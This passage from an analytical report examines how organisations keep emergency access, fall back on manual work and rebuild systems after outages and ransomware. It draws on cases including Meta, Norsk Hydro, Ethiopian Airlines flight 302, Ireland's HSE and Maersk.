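A second outage, on 5 December, affected 28 per cent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says that in both outages the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, and that circular dependencies sometimes slowed them further. Customers had the same problem in November, because the login page for their control panel used a Cloudflare product that was itself down. Anyone not already logged in could not change their settings, even to route traffic around Cloudflare.

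Cloudflare had "break glass" procedures, which give selected staff extra powers in an emergency. Its *Code Orange* update of 2026 says these were not enough because only a handful of people could use them and they gave access to only a few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them on 7 April 2026. It did this without abandoning its usual access controls, which is some evidence that security and quick recovery conflict less than Janardhan's defence suggests. No real outage has yet tested the new arrangements as severely as the old ones.

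### What a separate way in costs

Some out-of-band access is cheap. A SIM card from a rival company costs a few dollars, and Rogers could have kept hundreds on hand for its managers. A second network with its own routers and cables costs far more and needs staff to maintain it.

Rogers also decided to spend C$261 million splitting its core so that one fault could not take down mobile and home services together. Xona Partners consider this a reasonable choice but not an obvious one, because two cores are more expensive and complicated to run, and many large operators have only one. Rogers (2022) put the credits it gave customers after the outage at about C$150 million, so the split would have to prevent two such outages to pay for itself in credits alone. The outage also caused other losses, but Rogers told the regulator that it could not quantify the direct economic losses.

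After 2021, Meta considered placing some of its monitoring with an outside provider but decided against it. Moving everything would have cost too much. A smaller outside copy would have been affordable, but the company could not tell in advance which data it would need. Its engineers would also have had to use an unfamiliar tool during a severe outage. This last objection is a good one, though regular practice would weaken it. Meta chose instead to make its internal monitoring sturdier, which leaves the company exposed if all its internal systems fail at once.

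Attackers can also use a separate way in. Out-of-band access is especially attractive to them because it is meant to reach the most important equipment and to keep working when the normal defences fail. The devices that San Francisco's staff found in Childs's laboratory were a form of out-of-band access that the city did not control.

Xona Partners argue that a separate management network is easier to protect than the main one, since customers and ordinary applications normally can't reach it. This helps against outsiders but does little against someone who has stolen an engineer's password, and adding people to an emergency list creates more passwords to steal. Attackers can also learn from recovery methods. Gujer and a colleague were about to run a course on defeating some BitLocker set-ups, aimed mainly at professional security testers and forensic examiners but also useful to administrators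 who had lost their keys.

An organisation can reduce the risk by requiring two people to open the emergency route, raising an alarm whenever anyone uses it, and making the access expire after a few hours. Each precaution must also work during an outage. An alarm sent over the failed network, or a second approver nobody can phone, would recreate the original problem.

### Finding the loop first

Meta narrowly avoided another long outage in March 2025. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same incident. Meta uses a scheduler to start and stop programs across its machines. A faulty new version began stopping programs that should have kept running, including a database that the scheduler needed. The scheduler then stopped working, and engineers could not undo the update in the normal way because that required the scheduler.

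Meta's designers had tried to rule out this kind of loop, but one had gone unnoticed. The company recovered much better than in 2021 for two reasons. It had released the update in stages, so only one data centre failed and engineers could send its users' traffic elsewhere. Engineers also had an emergency tool that could start programs without a scheduler. They used it to launch a temporary copy with the faulty code switched off, which let them restore the rest of the data centre. Lopreiato and colleagues believe the incident would have been much worse if the company had not built and tested the tool beforehand. Meta now makes its teams practise with it, because real emergencies are too rare to keep their skills up.

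Meta has also made its drills harsher. *Lights out systems on* (2026) describes how the company cut the power to an entire region (a group of data centres that share power and network connections) without taking protective steps first. Meta began with copies of regions and new sites not yet in service, moved on to small working regions, and only then cut off large ones. It accepted brief errors and a limited number of broken machines, but not lost data or lasting damage.

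These tests exposed a fault that matters for any stop command. When power fails, Meta sends programs a shutdown signal. The signal also shut down the control programs that were sending it, so some programs never received it and kept running with nothing in charge of them. Meta fixed this by letting the control programs ignore shutdown signals related to power. Meta (2023) had already stated the general rule that a control system must be immune to the signals it manages. But somebody still needs another way to stop the control system itself.

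Even with all this practice, Meta has still needed physical access to its equipment. *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (Mitra, 2026) describes an outage in December 2024, when a configuration change spread routing errors to every region. Reversing the change did not help, because the routing was already inconsistent. Staff had to switch equipment off and on again in the data centres, and full recovery took several more days.

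The company has since given its engineers AI agents that investigate faults and suggest repairs. Mitra reports that the median time from detecting a problem to containing it has fallen from about 9.5 hours to 3.8. The agent's first guess at the cause is right about 40 per cent of the time, and an engineer normally decides what to do with it. Mitra thinks an agent might have turned the 2024 outage into a 15-minute investigation. To do that, it would have had to act before the errors spread and keep running while the network around it was failing. An agent hosted in the same data centres could go down along with the other repair tools, and engineers who relied on it would then have to find the fault without it.

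## Doing the work by hand when the system is off

An organisation can stop a faulty system more readily if people can do its work in the meantime. The longer the system runs well, the less likely this is, because the people who used to do the work get out of practice, change jobs or retire. Managers often assume that staff could take over again because they did the work before the system arrived.

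### Why the ability fades

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators can struggle to take over from automated systems, writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much of their job as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. But they have lost the easy, routine work that used to keep them in practice.

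Taking over a process by hand requires skill. An experienced operator moves it to a new setting with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. This skill deteriorates without use, and somebody who has spent years watching screens may be a beginner again. When that person has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual and have more to do.

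Operators also need to remember how the plant behaves, and people recall best what they use often. They must also know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to act quickly on an alarm has very little information to go on. Constant watching would help, but even a well-motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little is happening.

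Former manual operators ran many of the first automated plants, and Bainbridge worried that these plants relied on skills that later staff would never acquire. An organisation could therefore have a sound manual fallback for a decade, then lose it within a few years as those operators retired, without changing its plans.

Bainbridge's main remedy was for operators to practise, either by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, by training on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should also cover general strategies. Bainbridge thought the machine should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to be kept stable. The most successful automated systems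 may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. At one plant, operators gave themselves practice by switching the process to manual at night when no managers were present.

The paper is short, relies on other people's experiments, and gives no figures for how quickly skills fade. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, a 2017 review of the paper, still proposed research on the issues the original paper had raised.

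### Measuring the loss

Skills fade at different rates. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports a study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and handle the controls, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. A drill that only tests whether people can work the controls could therefore miss the more serious loss.

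The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, whether doctors used it depended on the date of the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

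Before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were otherwise alike, the doctors were missing about a fifth of the cases they would previously have caught. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

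The study cannot show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI throughout. Other changes over the same period could have caused it. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The doctors were also busier, with total examinations, including those using AI, rising from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors find less.

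Three months is also a surprisingly short time for such experienced people to lose a skill. They may instead have picked up a habit, such as waiting for the software to mark something. The difference matters to an organisation planning a fallback, because people might drop a habit within days of losing the software but need months to relearn a skill. A better experiment would give AI to some centres at random, measure unaided performance at every centre, and then take the AI away to see how quickly the doctors recover.

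### Norsk Hydro's month of workarounds

In March 2019, ransomware spread through the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro's computers worldwide. This type of malicious software encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. According to *Cyber attack*, Hydro's own summary, the attack affected the entire organisation, but four of the five divisions produced close to their normal output using "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures".

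Hydro switched its Norwegian smelters, which make the raw metal, to partly manual operation to protect them from the infection, Insurance Journal (2019) reported two days after the attack. A smelter can't easily be switched off, because the molten metal would solidify in its cells. Running the smelters partly by hand let Hydro isolate them from the infected network without stopping them.

Extruded Solutions, the largest division, had a much harder time. It turns aluminium ingots into parts for carmakers, builders and other customers. Hydro shut some of its plants after the attack, and on 21 March the division was working at half its capacity. A week later the company gave these figures in Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*:

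| Part of the company | Output on 28 March 2019 |
|---|---|
| Energy | Normal |
| Bauxite & Alumina | Normal |
| Primary Metal | Normal, with more manual work |
| Rolled Products | Normal, with more manual work |
| Extruded Solutions: Extrusion Europe, Extrusion North America and Precision Tubing | 80–85 per cent |
| Extruded Solutions: Building Systems | 40–50 per cent |

Building Systems had been almost at a standstill two days earlier. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27* (2019) said that the unit had only just restarted production and that nobody yet knew how long a full recovery would take.

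Hydro did not explain in these updates why the divisions fared so differently. One likely reason is that some need more detailed information than others. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, and its staff can see what has to be done. A plant that makes parts to order must know which customer wants which shape, in what quantity and by when. If that information is on an encrypted server, the plant's workers don't know what to make, even if they are skilled and their machines are undamaged.

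Tidy (2019), in the BBC report *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m*, described Hydro's staff working with pen and paper. In some cases, long-retired workers came back to help their former colleagues run things the old way. This illustrates Bainbridge's worry about later generations. Hydro could still call on people who had learned the work before computers did it, but ten years later there might have been far fewer of them.

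The plants also improvised, and on 1 April Hydro described "a lot of workarounds and local variations from plant to plant" in the extrusion business. This probably helped the recovery, because each plant could use whatever people and records it had. It also suggests that the company was not following a single tested plan, and that head office would have found it hard to predict which plants would cope.

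Recovery then slowed. The three main extrusion units were at 85 per cent of normal output on 1 April, and Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019) gives about the same figure for the division three weeks later. Adding up the published percentages suggests that these units lost roughly one week's production in the first five weeks, compared with all five if they had stayed shut.

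The manual work was still expensive. AlCircle's *Hydro's Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity* reports the company's preliminary estimate of NOK 300–350 million (about $40 million) for the first full week. By June the BBC put the cost at £45 million. But the fallback largely worked, giving Hydro time to check and clean all its PCs and servers while most customers still got their metal.

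### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Like Hydro, the crew of the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed on 10 March 2019 had a manual fallback, a wheel beside each pilot's seat. They could not regain control with it, and all 157 people on board died.

An airliner's stabiliser is the small horizontal wing at its tail. Pilots "trim" the aircraft by tilting the stabiliser until the nose stays where they want it without constant pressure on the control column. They normally use thumb switches that control an electric motor, but they can also move the stabiliser by hand with the wheel. The 737 MAX also had software called MCAS, which used the motor to push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, that sensor began giving wildly wrong readings.

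Ethiopia's official report, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what followed. MCAS first pushed the nose down at 5:40:00, for nine seconds. The captain trimmed up for two seconds, which reversed only a little of the movement. MCAS acted again at 5:40:22, and the captain trimmed up for nine seconds. The first officer then suggested using the cut-out switches, which disconnect the motor, and the captain agreed. The pilots had diagnosed the problem and used the stop command within about 38 seconds of the first activation.

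The stop command worked, and the stabiliser did not move when MCAS gave a third nose-down order at 5:40:43. But it was already tilted so far that the pilots had to pull on their control columns with an average force of 94 pounds, about 43 kilograms, to keep the aircraft up. They had also disconnected the motor that could have corrected the tilt, so they could only correct it by turning a wheel by hand.

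The first officer tried the wheel about a minute later and within seconds told the captain it was not working. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying at 340 knots or more. At such speeds the air presses hard on the tail, which makes the stabiliser hard to turn, and pulling on the column makes it harder. According to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*, which describes the investigators' work on the wheel, Boeing calculated that the first officer would have needed a force of 42 to 53 pounds. Correcting the tilt would have taken 40 turns. In simulator trials with a tilt at least as bad, the wheel could not be moved at all above 220 knots. The calculation and the trials disagree on how stiff the wheel was, but neither suggests that a pilot could have made 40 turns in time.

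The pilots held the aircraft up by force for another minute and a quarter. Then they reconnected the motor, trimmed up twice, very briefly, and tried to engage the autopilot, which did not engage. At 5:43:21, five seconds after their last trim input, MCAS pushed the nose down for the fourth time, and the recordings ended 23 seconds later.

### Who was at fault, and what the wheel needed

The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS, according to *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary. All ten contributing factors they listed concern the aircraft's design, Boeing's assumptions, or the training and information Boeing supplied. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and deal with it using existing procedures. Its course for pilots moving to the MAX did not mention MCAS.

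After an earlier MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the danger. It told pilots to use the cut-out switches, but warned that the stabiliser could reach its limit unless they first countered the movement completely with the electric trim. The order is crucial because a crew that uses the motor to trim until the column feels light, and only then disconnects the motor, has little left to correct with the wheel. Flight 302's crew disconnected the motor while the aircraft was still badly out of trim.

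American and French investigators thought the Ethiopian report had neglected the crew's performance. The US National Transportation Safety Board argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. It counted their inadequate use of electric trim and their failure to manage engine power among the causes. In *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the French agency BEA agreed about the part MCAS had played, but criticised the crew's actions from the first minute, before MCAS activated. They did not complete the procedures for a stall warning or for unreliable airspeed, and they left the engines at take-off power. The high speed and poor trim together made the forces on the column and the wheel unmanageable. BEA also criticised the airline for distributing the MCAS information through an electronic system that could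 not show whether pilots had understood it.

Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators* reports that the Ethiopian side attributed the crew's departures from procedure to extreme stress. A false stall warning was shaking the captain's control column, his airspeed and altitude readings were wrong, and the ground-proximity alarm sounded repeatedly. The first officer had 361 hours of flying experience. Even the captain's attempts to engage the autopilot had some logic, because Boeing's bulletin had said the fault occurred only in manual flight.

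BEA's best evidence against the crew is that pilots in simulator sessions found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed, though those pilots presumably knew what they were there to test. The American claim that the aircraft was recoverable may well be right, and it is compatible with the Ethiopian view that Boeing expected too much of the crew. The trim wheel was a usable fallback only if the crew had already reduced power and trimmed the aircraft. They had about half a minute to do this, amid several misleading alarms, and nobody had trained them for it.

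Regulators treated the problem as one of both design and people. TTG's *European aviation regulator sets out 737 Max concerns* reports that the European authority, EASA, asked whether an average pilot was strong enough to turn the manual wheel. In its *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*, EASA required new software, rewiring, revised manuals and procedures, and pilot training, and insisted that these measures were complete only as a package. Boeing's new training included exercises with the manual wheel.

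### Testing a fallback

A fallback needs enough people with current skills and the right information, and it has to work in the conditions a real failure would create. Hydro's smelters met all four requirements. Its Building Systems plants probably lacked information, and the fallback on flight 302 did not work in the conditions at the time.

How many people are enough depends on how long the system will be off. In the dairy example, a paper list that covered two-thirds of the collections stretched the tolerable outage from two days to six. More generally, if a service can survive a complete stop for a time *T*, and people can handle a fraction *f* of the normal work, the tolerable outage becomes:

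*T* ÷ (1 − *f*)

A factory whose customers hold one week's stock can stop for a week before they run out. At half its normal output it has two weeks, and at 85 per cent it has nearly seven. The last few points of capacity therefore add far more time than the first few. These figures hold only if people can keep up the pace, which gets harder after weeks of long shifts, and only where work can wait. Pilots can't postpone flying an aircraft, so turning a wheel half as far as necessary gains them very little.

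Managers can estimate *f* before a crisis. If software handles 3,000 insurance claims a day and a trained person can handle 30, doing all the work by hand takes 100 people. An office that has kept 40 can process 40 per cent of the claims at best. Organisations often cut these jobs early because the savings help to pay for the new system, as Canada's government did with its experienced pay advisers. Hydro was lucky to have retired workers it could call on, and few organisations could list theirs by name and phone number.

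Organisations need to measure their staff's current skills, because people are poor judges of abilities they haven't used lately. The Polish centres could detect a possible decline only because their doctors kept doing some examinations without AI and somebody counted the results. Regular work without the tool preserves a skill and lets an organisation measure it. If a tool doubles what each person can do, working without it one day in twenty reduces total output by only 2.5 per cent. In medicine, though, a patient examined without the tool might get worse care, so simulators or recorded cases are a better choice.

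To work by hand, people need information stored where the failure cannot reach it. A plant could print its next fortnight's orders every evening. Hospital staff can write new notes on paper, as they did in Ireland in 2021, but doctors still need existing records, such as those of a patient's allergies. People must also know which source to believe. On flight 302, the first officer's instruments showed the correct airspeed throughout, while the captain, who was flying, had false readings.

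When planning a drill, the conditions of a real failure are the easiest thing to overlook. A team that practises on a quiet morning after an orderly shutdown doesn't learn whether it could cope with a real failure, in which staff inherit whatever the system has already done, such as tilting a stabiliser the wrong way or filling a warehouse with wrongly labelled parcels. A realistic exercise should start from a similar state, with ordinary staff on duty and the alarms sounding. It should also check whether the stop command disables a tool that people need for the repair and, if so, what they must do with that tool before using the command.

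## Rebuilding a system when every copy may be compromised

While people do the work by hand, engineers have to restore the system. After an ordinary fault, they can usually reverse a change or delete a bad file, as CrowdStrike's customers did. An attack is harder to undo because an intruder with administrator privileges could have altered any machine or backup within reach. The organisation then needs a clean restore, using copies known to be free of the intruder's changes.

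### What ransomware takes away

After a ransomware attack, the patient records or customer orders are still on the disks, but nobody can read them without a key, which the criminals offer to sell. Many kinds of ransomware also try to prevent recovery. Windows, for example, can keep earlier versions of files, called "shadow copies", on the same machine. *Inhibit System Recovery*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists many ransomware programs that delete these copies.

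Losing the login directory can be worse than losing data. Most large organisations that use Windows rely on Active Directory, a service that records every user and machine and controls who may log in to what. Servers called domain controllers hold copies of the directory. Without a working directory, engineers could have a perfect backup of the payroll system and still be unable to let the payroll staff log in. Attackers want the directory because an administrator's account there gives access to almost every other machine.

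The organisation also can no longer trust machines that still work. A PC that starts normally may contain a hidden program that lets the intruder back in, so engineers have to treat every machine as possibly compromised.

### The order of a clean restore

Engineers first isolate the machines from each other and from the internet. This stops the encryption from spreading and cuts off the intruder, but it also takes down any services that were still running.

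The engineers then rebuild the login directory, because most other systems need it to identify their users. An old copy of the directory contains the passwords that the intruder stole, so after restoring it, the engineers also have to change the password of every important account.

Next they recover the data from copies the attacker could not reach, such as tapes in a locked room. Restoring the newest copy loses the least work, but that copy is also the most likely to contain the intruder's programs. Engineers can use it with less risk if they reinstall Windows and the applications from the makers' originals and take only the data from the backup. This is slower because somebody has to set up each machine again.

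Organisations restore services in order of priority, but services can depend on other systems. A hospital may want its laboratory system back first, but that system might need a database on one server, storage on another and a link to the patient register. The priority list has to include these dependencies, or engineers will discover them one at a time during the rebuild.

Finally, somebody checks each machine before it rejoins the network. A single infected machine could start the whole thing again.

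### Ireland's health service, May 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) provides Ireland's public health care, with more than 130,000 staff and 70,000 computers and other devices at about 4,000 locations. Its board commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which traces the attack to 18 March 2021, when an employee opened a malicious Excel file. The intruder had access to the HSE's systems for eight weeks before doing any visible damage.

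The HSE had several warnings in that time. On 31 March the antivirus software on the employee's PC detected two tools that ransomware gangs commonly use, but the HSE had set the software to record them without blocking them. From 7 May there were alerts on servers too. Nobody at the HSE noticed them until its security supplier sent emails on 12 and 13 May, and even then staff only scanned two servers and asked for others to be restarted. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin also reported suspicious activity from two addresses. These turned out to be the HSE's own servers, but the HSE staff who investigated concluded that Beaumont was the threat to the HSE.

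Beaumont and the Department of Health had seen the same intruder, called in specialists and prevented widespread encryption of their systems. The Department had tendered for a monitoring service that cost €61,000 for three years, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack*, a chapter by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General. The HSE is far larger than the Department and would have had to pay much more, but its direct costs from the attack came to €51 million in 2021 alone.

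The attackers started encrypting data at about 1 a.m. on 14 May. Hospitals began reporting trouble at 2:50 a.m., and shortly after 5 a.m. the HSE's engineers decided to disconnect the national health network. By 10 a.m. the HSE was switching off all its systems, infected or not. PwC considered this the most pragmatic choice, because the network had few internal barriers and nobody had planned a more selective shutdown.

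HSE management told the reviewers that the attack had encrypted 80 per cent of its IT environment. Investigators found encrypted files on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations, including some at hospitals that ran their own systems. The attack probably hit most of the roughly 4,500 servers the HSE managed, but 3,500 is a small share of its PCs. The investigators' count is a minimum, because staff had rebuilt some machines before anyone could examine them. The HSE eventually had to restore more than 87,000 systems, about fourteen times the number on which investigators had found encrypted files.

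### Recovering without a plan

The HSE had neither planned nor rehearsed a recovery from ransomware on this scale. It had no offline copies of its network diagrams, no central list of staff contact details and no up-to-date register of its applications. During the crisis, staff had to find out what each application did, who was responsible for it and which servers it needed. A few overworked people held much of this knowledge, so other teams often had to wait for them.

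The login directory was the only part of the HSE's systems with a written recovery plan, and the HSE had its main directory working again within days. The plan may have sped up the recovery, though one case is little evidence.

At first the IT teams concentrated on seven clinical applications from a list drawn up under European security rules. After about a week they switched to restoring complete clinical services, including everything that each service depended on. PwC gives the following progress:

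| Date in 2021 | Days since the attack | Servers decrypted | Applications restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | 31 | 47% | 51% |
| 20 July | 67 | 94% | 86% |
| 17 August | 95 | 100% | 95% |
| 21 September | 130 | 100% | 99% |

Decrypting a server was not enough to restore the service it ran. Some users found their mailboxes empty after the email system came back. Staff made more than 38,000 requests for help with email, over half of them after 20 July.

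The HSE and Mandiant, the security firm leading its technical response, devised a "go-to-green" process, which set requirements that each machine had to meet before it could reconnect. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General, hospitals where the attackers had been active passed through three "gateways". They first ran their internal systems without the internet, then with a few permitted connections, and then normally. The last of these hospitals finished on 10 September.

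These checks were slow and not always followed. At least once, somebody reconnected a possibly infected machine before Mandiant had cleared it. Waiting for central approval could also delay treatment. One hospital resumed urgent radiotherapy within the first week because it had brought in an outside firm, which declared the hospital's systems unaffected. PwC uses this example to argue for more local decisions, but also lists the same hospital among those where the ransomware ran, and does not explain the contradiction.

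Radiotherapy stopped at five centres in the days after the attack. Some patients were partway through a course of treatment, which the hospitals could not safely continue without their treatment plans. The HSE arranged urgent care at private hospitals. Although the HSE regained control of its systems, this was a failed takeback because, for services like these, the outage lasted longer than patients could safely wait. Nobody has measured the harm to patients well. The records from those weeks are incomplete, and the reviewers could not separate the effects of the attack from those of Covid-19 and staff shortages.

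The €51 million leaves out the costs of independently run hospitals and the time staff spent keeping paper records and typing them up afterwards. The HSE first estimated that the security improvements the review recommended would cost almost €657 million over seven years.

### What the attackers' key did

The criminals demanded almost $20 million, and the HSE says it neither paid nor negotiated. On 20 May the criminals posted a decryption key anyway. Mandiant confirmed the key worked, reverse-engineered the criminals' software and built a more stable tool. Staff had to load this tool on to each affected device.

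Until then, the HSE had been restoring systems from backups. The attack had encrypted some of the online backups, and the HSE copied backups to offline tape only periodically. In 2019 its internal auditors had reported that it had no standard approach to backup and recovery across its data centres. PwC concluded that without the key the HSE would very probably have lost some data for good and taken considerably longer to recover. The reviewers could not say how much data or how much longer, and were unsure whether the HSE could have recovered every system.

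The decryption key was valuable, but 123 of the 130 days of recovery came after Mandiant had validated it. The HSE still had to decrypt the machines, check them, reconnect them in a sensible order and repair the applications. It also told the Comptroller and Auditor General that it could not retrieve some data.

A decryption key also cannot undo the theft of data. HHS's *Lessons Learned from the HSE Cyber Attack* (2022), a US health department briefing, puts the amount stolen at 700 gigabytes. The HSE obtained a court order prohibiting anyone from sharing the data, which may restrain newspapers and websites but is unlikely to deter criminals.

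Ireland was fortunate that the key worked so well. Some ransomware damages files so badly that no key can restore them. Coveware (2025), a firm that helps victims respond to attacks, found that a program called Obscura makes files larger than one gigabyte unrecoverable. Victims who ask for a few sample files to be decrypted before they pay may not discover this, because the samples are nearly always small. The largest files are often databases, whose loss would hurt an organisation most. Coveware has an interest in publicising the problem because it sells a tool for detecting such damage, but victims could still sensibly include a large file in the test.

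### Colonial Pipeline's payment

Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, paid a ransom for its decryption key in May 2021. The company shut the pipeline down itself, though the attack is often described as having done so. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), its chief executive told Congress that an employee found the ransom note on an office-network computer just before 5 a.m. on 7 May. A control-room supervisor then ordered a halt, in case the malicious software reached the separate network that operates the pipeline. Staff closed all 5,500 miles within about 15 minutes of starting.

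Colonial had given every employee the authority to stop work for safety, so nobody lost time seeking permission, as Knight Capital's staff may have done. But Colonial did not know how far the attackers had got, so it had to stop everything to be safe. It began returning the whole pipeline to service on the evening of 12 May, after five days of shortages and panic buying. If its engineers could have quickly confirmed that the operating network was clean, they might have kept some fuel moving.

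Colonial paid $4.4 million within hours of the attack. Fortune (2021) reported that the criminals' decryption tool was so slow that the company kept restoring systems from its own backups. A month later, Blount told senators that the tool had helped "to some degree", and the Los Angeles Times (2021) reported that Colonial was still working on a full restoration. According to Government Technology, the payment was unnecessary because the backups were good enough.

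But Colonial did not know that on the first day. It expected to need several days to find out whether its backups were usable, and thought that rebuilding without them could close the pipeline for a week. Blount said he wanted every option available. Other companies have reasoned the same way. A U.S. House of Representatives (2021) document on several ransomware attacks described companies under pressure to pay quickly because they were unsure how fast their backups would work and whether the criminals had stolen sensitive data. The law firm BakerHostetler found that 20 per cent of its clients who restored from backups in 2020 had also paid a ransom, according to SC Media.

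A company that regularly practises restoring its systems knows roughly how long it takes and whether the copies work. That removes much of the reason to pay a ransom, but not all of it, because an intruder could have tampered with the backups since the last successful test. The company can rule that out only for copies the intruder could not reach.

### Maersk's missing directory

On 27 June 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that looked like ransomware, spread through the Danish shipping company Maersk. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports a talk by Adam Banks, the company's former security chief, who ordered the network shut down after systems in offices around the world began behaving oddly. The shutdown took six to eight hours. Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

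Microsoft broke the encryption, but somebody would have had to decrypt each device separately, which Banks considered impractical. He decided that Maersk would reinstall its Windows machines from a new, clean version, and he believes this saved eight to ten days. The company trained sales and support staff to set up PCs so that its technicians could do the harder work. It planned to send out the new version on USB sticks, but no shop had enough, so it used the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to get the version to local offices.

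Maersk's data was in better shape than its PCs. The company had recent backups of most of its servers, and NotPetya had not infected its mainframes or its main storage network. But the backup index was on an infected server, and Maersk had no backup of its login directory. It had about 150 domain controllers, which constantly copied their data to each other so that any of them could replace the rest. Nobody had planned for losing all of them at once (Bekker 2018, quoting Andy Greenberg's history of the attack in *Wired*).

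One copy had survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Greenberg puts it in Ghana. In the passage quoted in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), the Ghana office's internet connection was too slow to send several hundred gigabytes and none of its staff had a British visa, so one of them flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London. Banks remembers the server being in Lagos, and says the company's jet collected the drive along with the local administrator. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that another Maersk security chief, Andy Powell, also placed it in Lagos. The handover in Nigeria may have caused the confusion. All of them agree that the only usable copy survived by accident.

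Accounts of how long Maersk's rebuild took range from ten days to three months. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Deloitte, one of the contractors, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that rebuilding the whole technology estate took five weeks. Banks says the business took three months to get fully back online. These figures are compatible if the first refers to the basic machines, the second to all the technology and the third to normal business. Ireland's applications also took longer to restore than its servers. An organisation that plans to recover in ten days will probably take longer.

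The costs are equally uncertain. ITPro gives a minimum of $250 million and Deloitte a reported $300 million in lost revenue, while Banks says the attack and recovery cost $700 million before counting lost revenue. If Banks and Deloitte are both right, the total was about $1 billion. Banks was speaking eight years later, and some of his numbers are hard to reconcile with other accounts. He recalls 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM, whereas Deloitte mentions a team of just over 130 of its own.

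### Luck and preparation

Maersk's 150 domain controllers looked like a very safe arrangement. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being out of action on a given day, independently of the others, the chance of losing all of them together would be one in 10<sup>150</sup>, which is effectively zero. But they were not independent, because one program could reach every controller over the same network. The risk is better described as:

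*chance of losing the directory ≈ chance that one attack reaches every online copy × chance that the offline copy fails*

Suppose an attack that can reach every online copy comes once in 50 years. With no offline copy, the yearly chance of losing the directory is one in 50, whether there are 15 controllers or 1,500. With one offline copy that fails a tenth of the time, the chance falls to one in 500. Banks thinks the surviving drive saved up to four weeks. Maersk could have deliberately secured the same benefit by regularly copying one controller to a disk and unplugging it, at a trivial cost for a company of its size. It would have had to guard the disk carefully, since a thief could use it to attack the passwords of everyone in the company.

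Maersk's recovery depended on preparation as well as luck. It had made server backups, and without them the surviving directory would have let staff log in to very little. The Cipher Brief is right that a company's survival shouldn't depend on luck, but it overstates the problem when it blames a complete absence of backups. Maersk also had the money to hire help on a huge scale, and Banks credits its openness about the attack, which led other firms to lend it engineers. CIO Dive reports the chairman as saying that such a rebuild would normally take six months, and that Maersk's volume fell by only 20 per cent while it had almost no IT.

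Ireland was lucky in a different way, because the attackers gave away the decryption key and had used fairly simple methods. PwC points out that the damage would have been much greater if they had set out to destroy data, targeted medical devices or used software that spread by itself, as NotPetya did. The HSE's preparation was mainly its directory plan and its recent experience of running a crisis during the pandemic. Its staff and outside helpers, including the army, improvised most of the rest. They did this well, so later accounts could easily credit their effort for what the key achieved.

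### Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers

A slow restore also hurts businesses that the attackers did not target. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production at its British factories on 1 September 2025 after a cyberattack. On 23 September, it extended the pause until 1 October while it planned a phased restart (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025). teiss reports that production resumed in stages from early October, first at key British sites and a factory in Slovakia.

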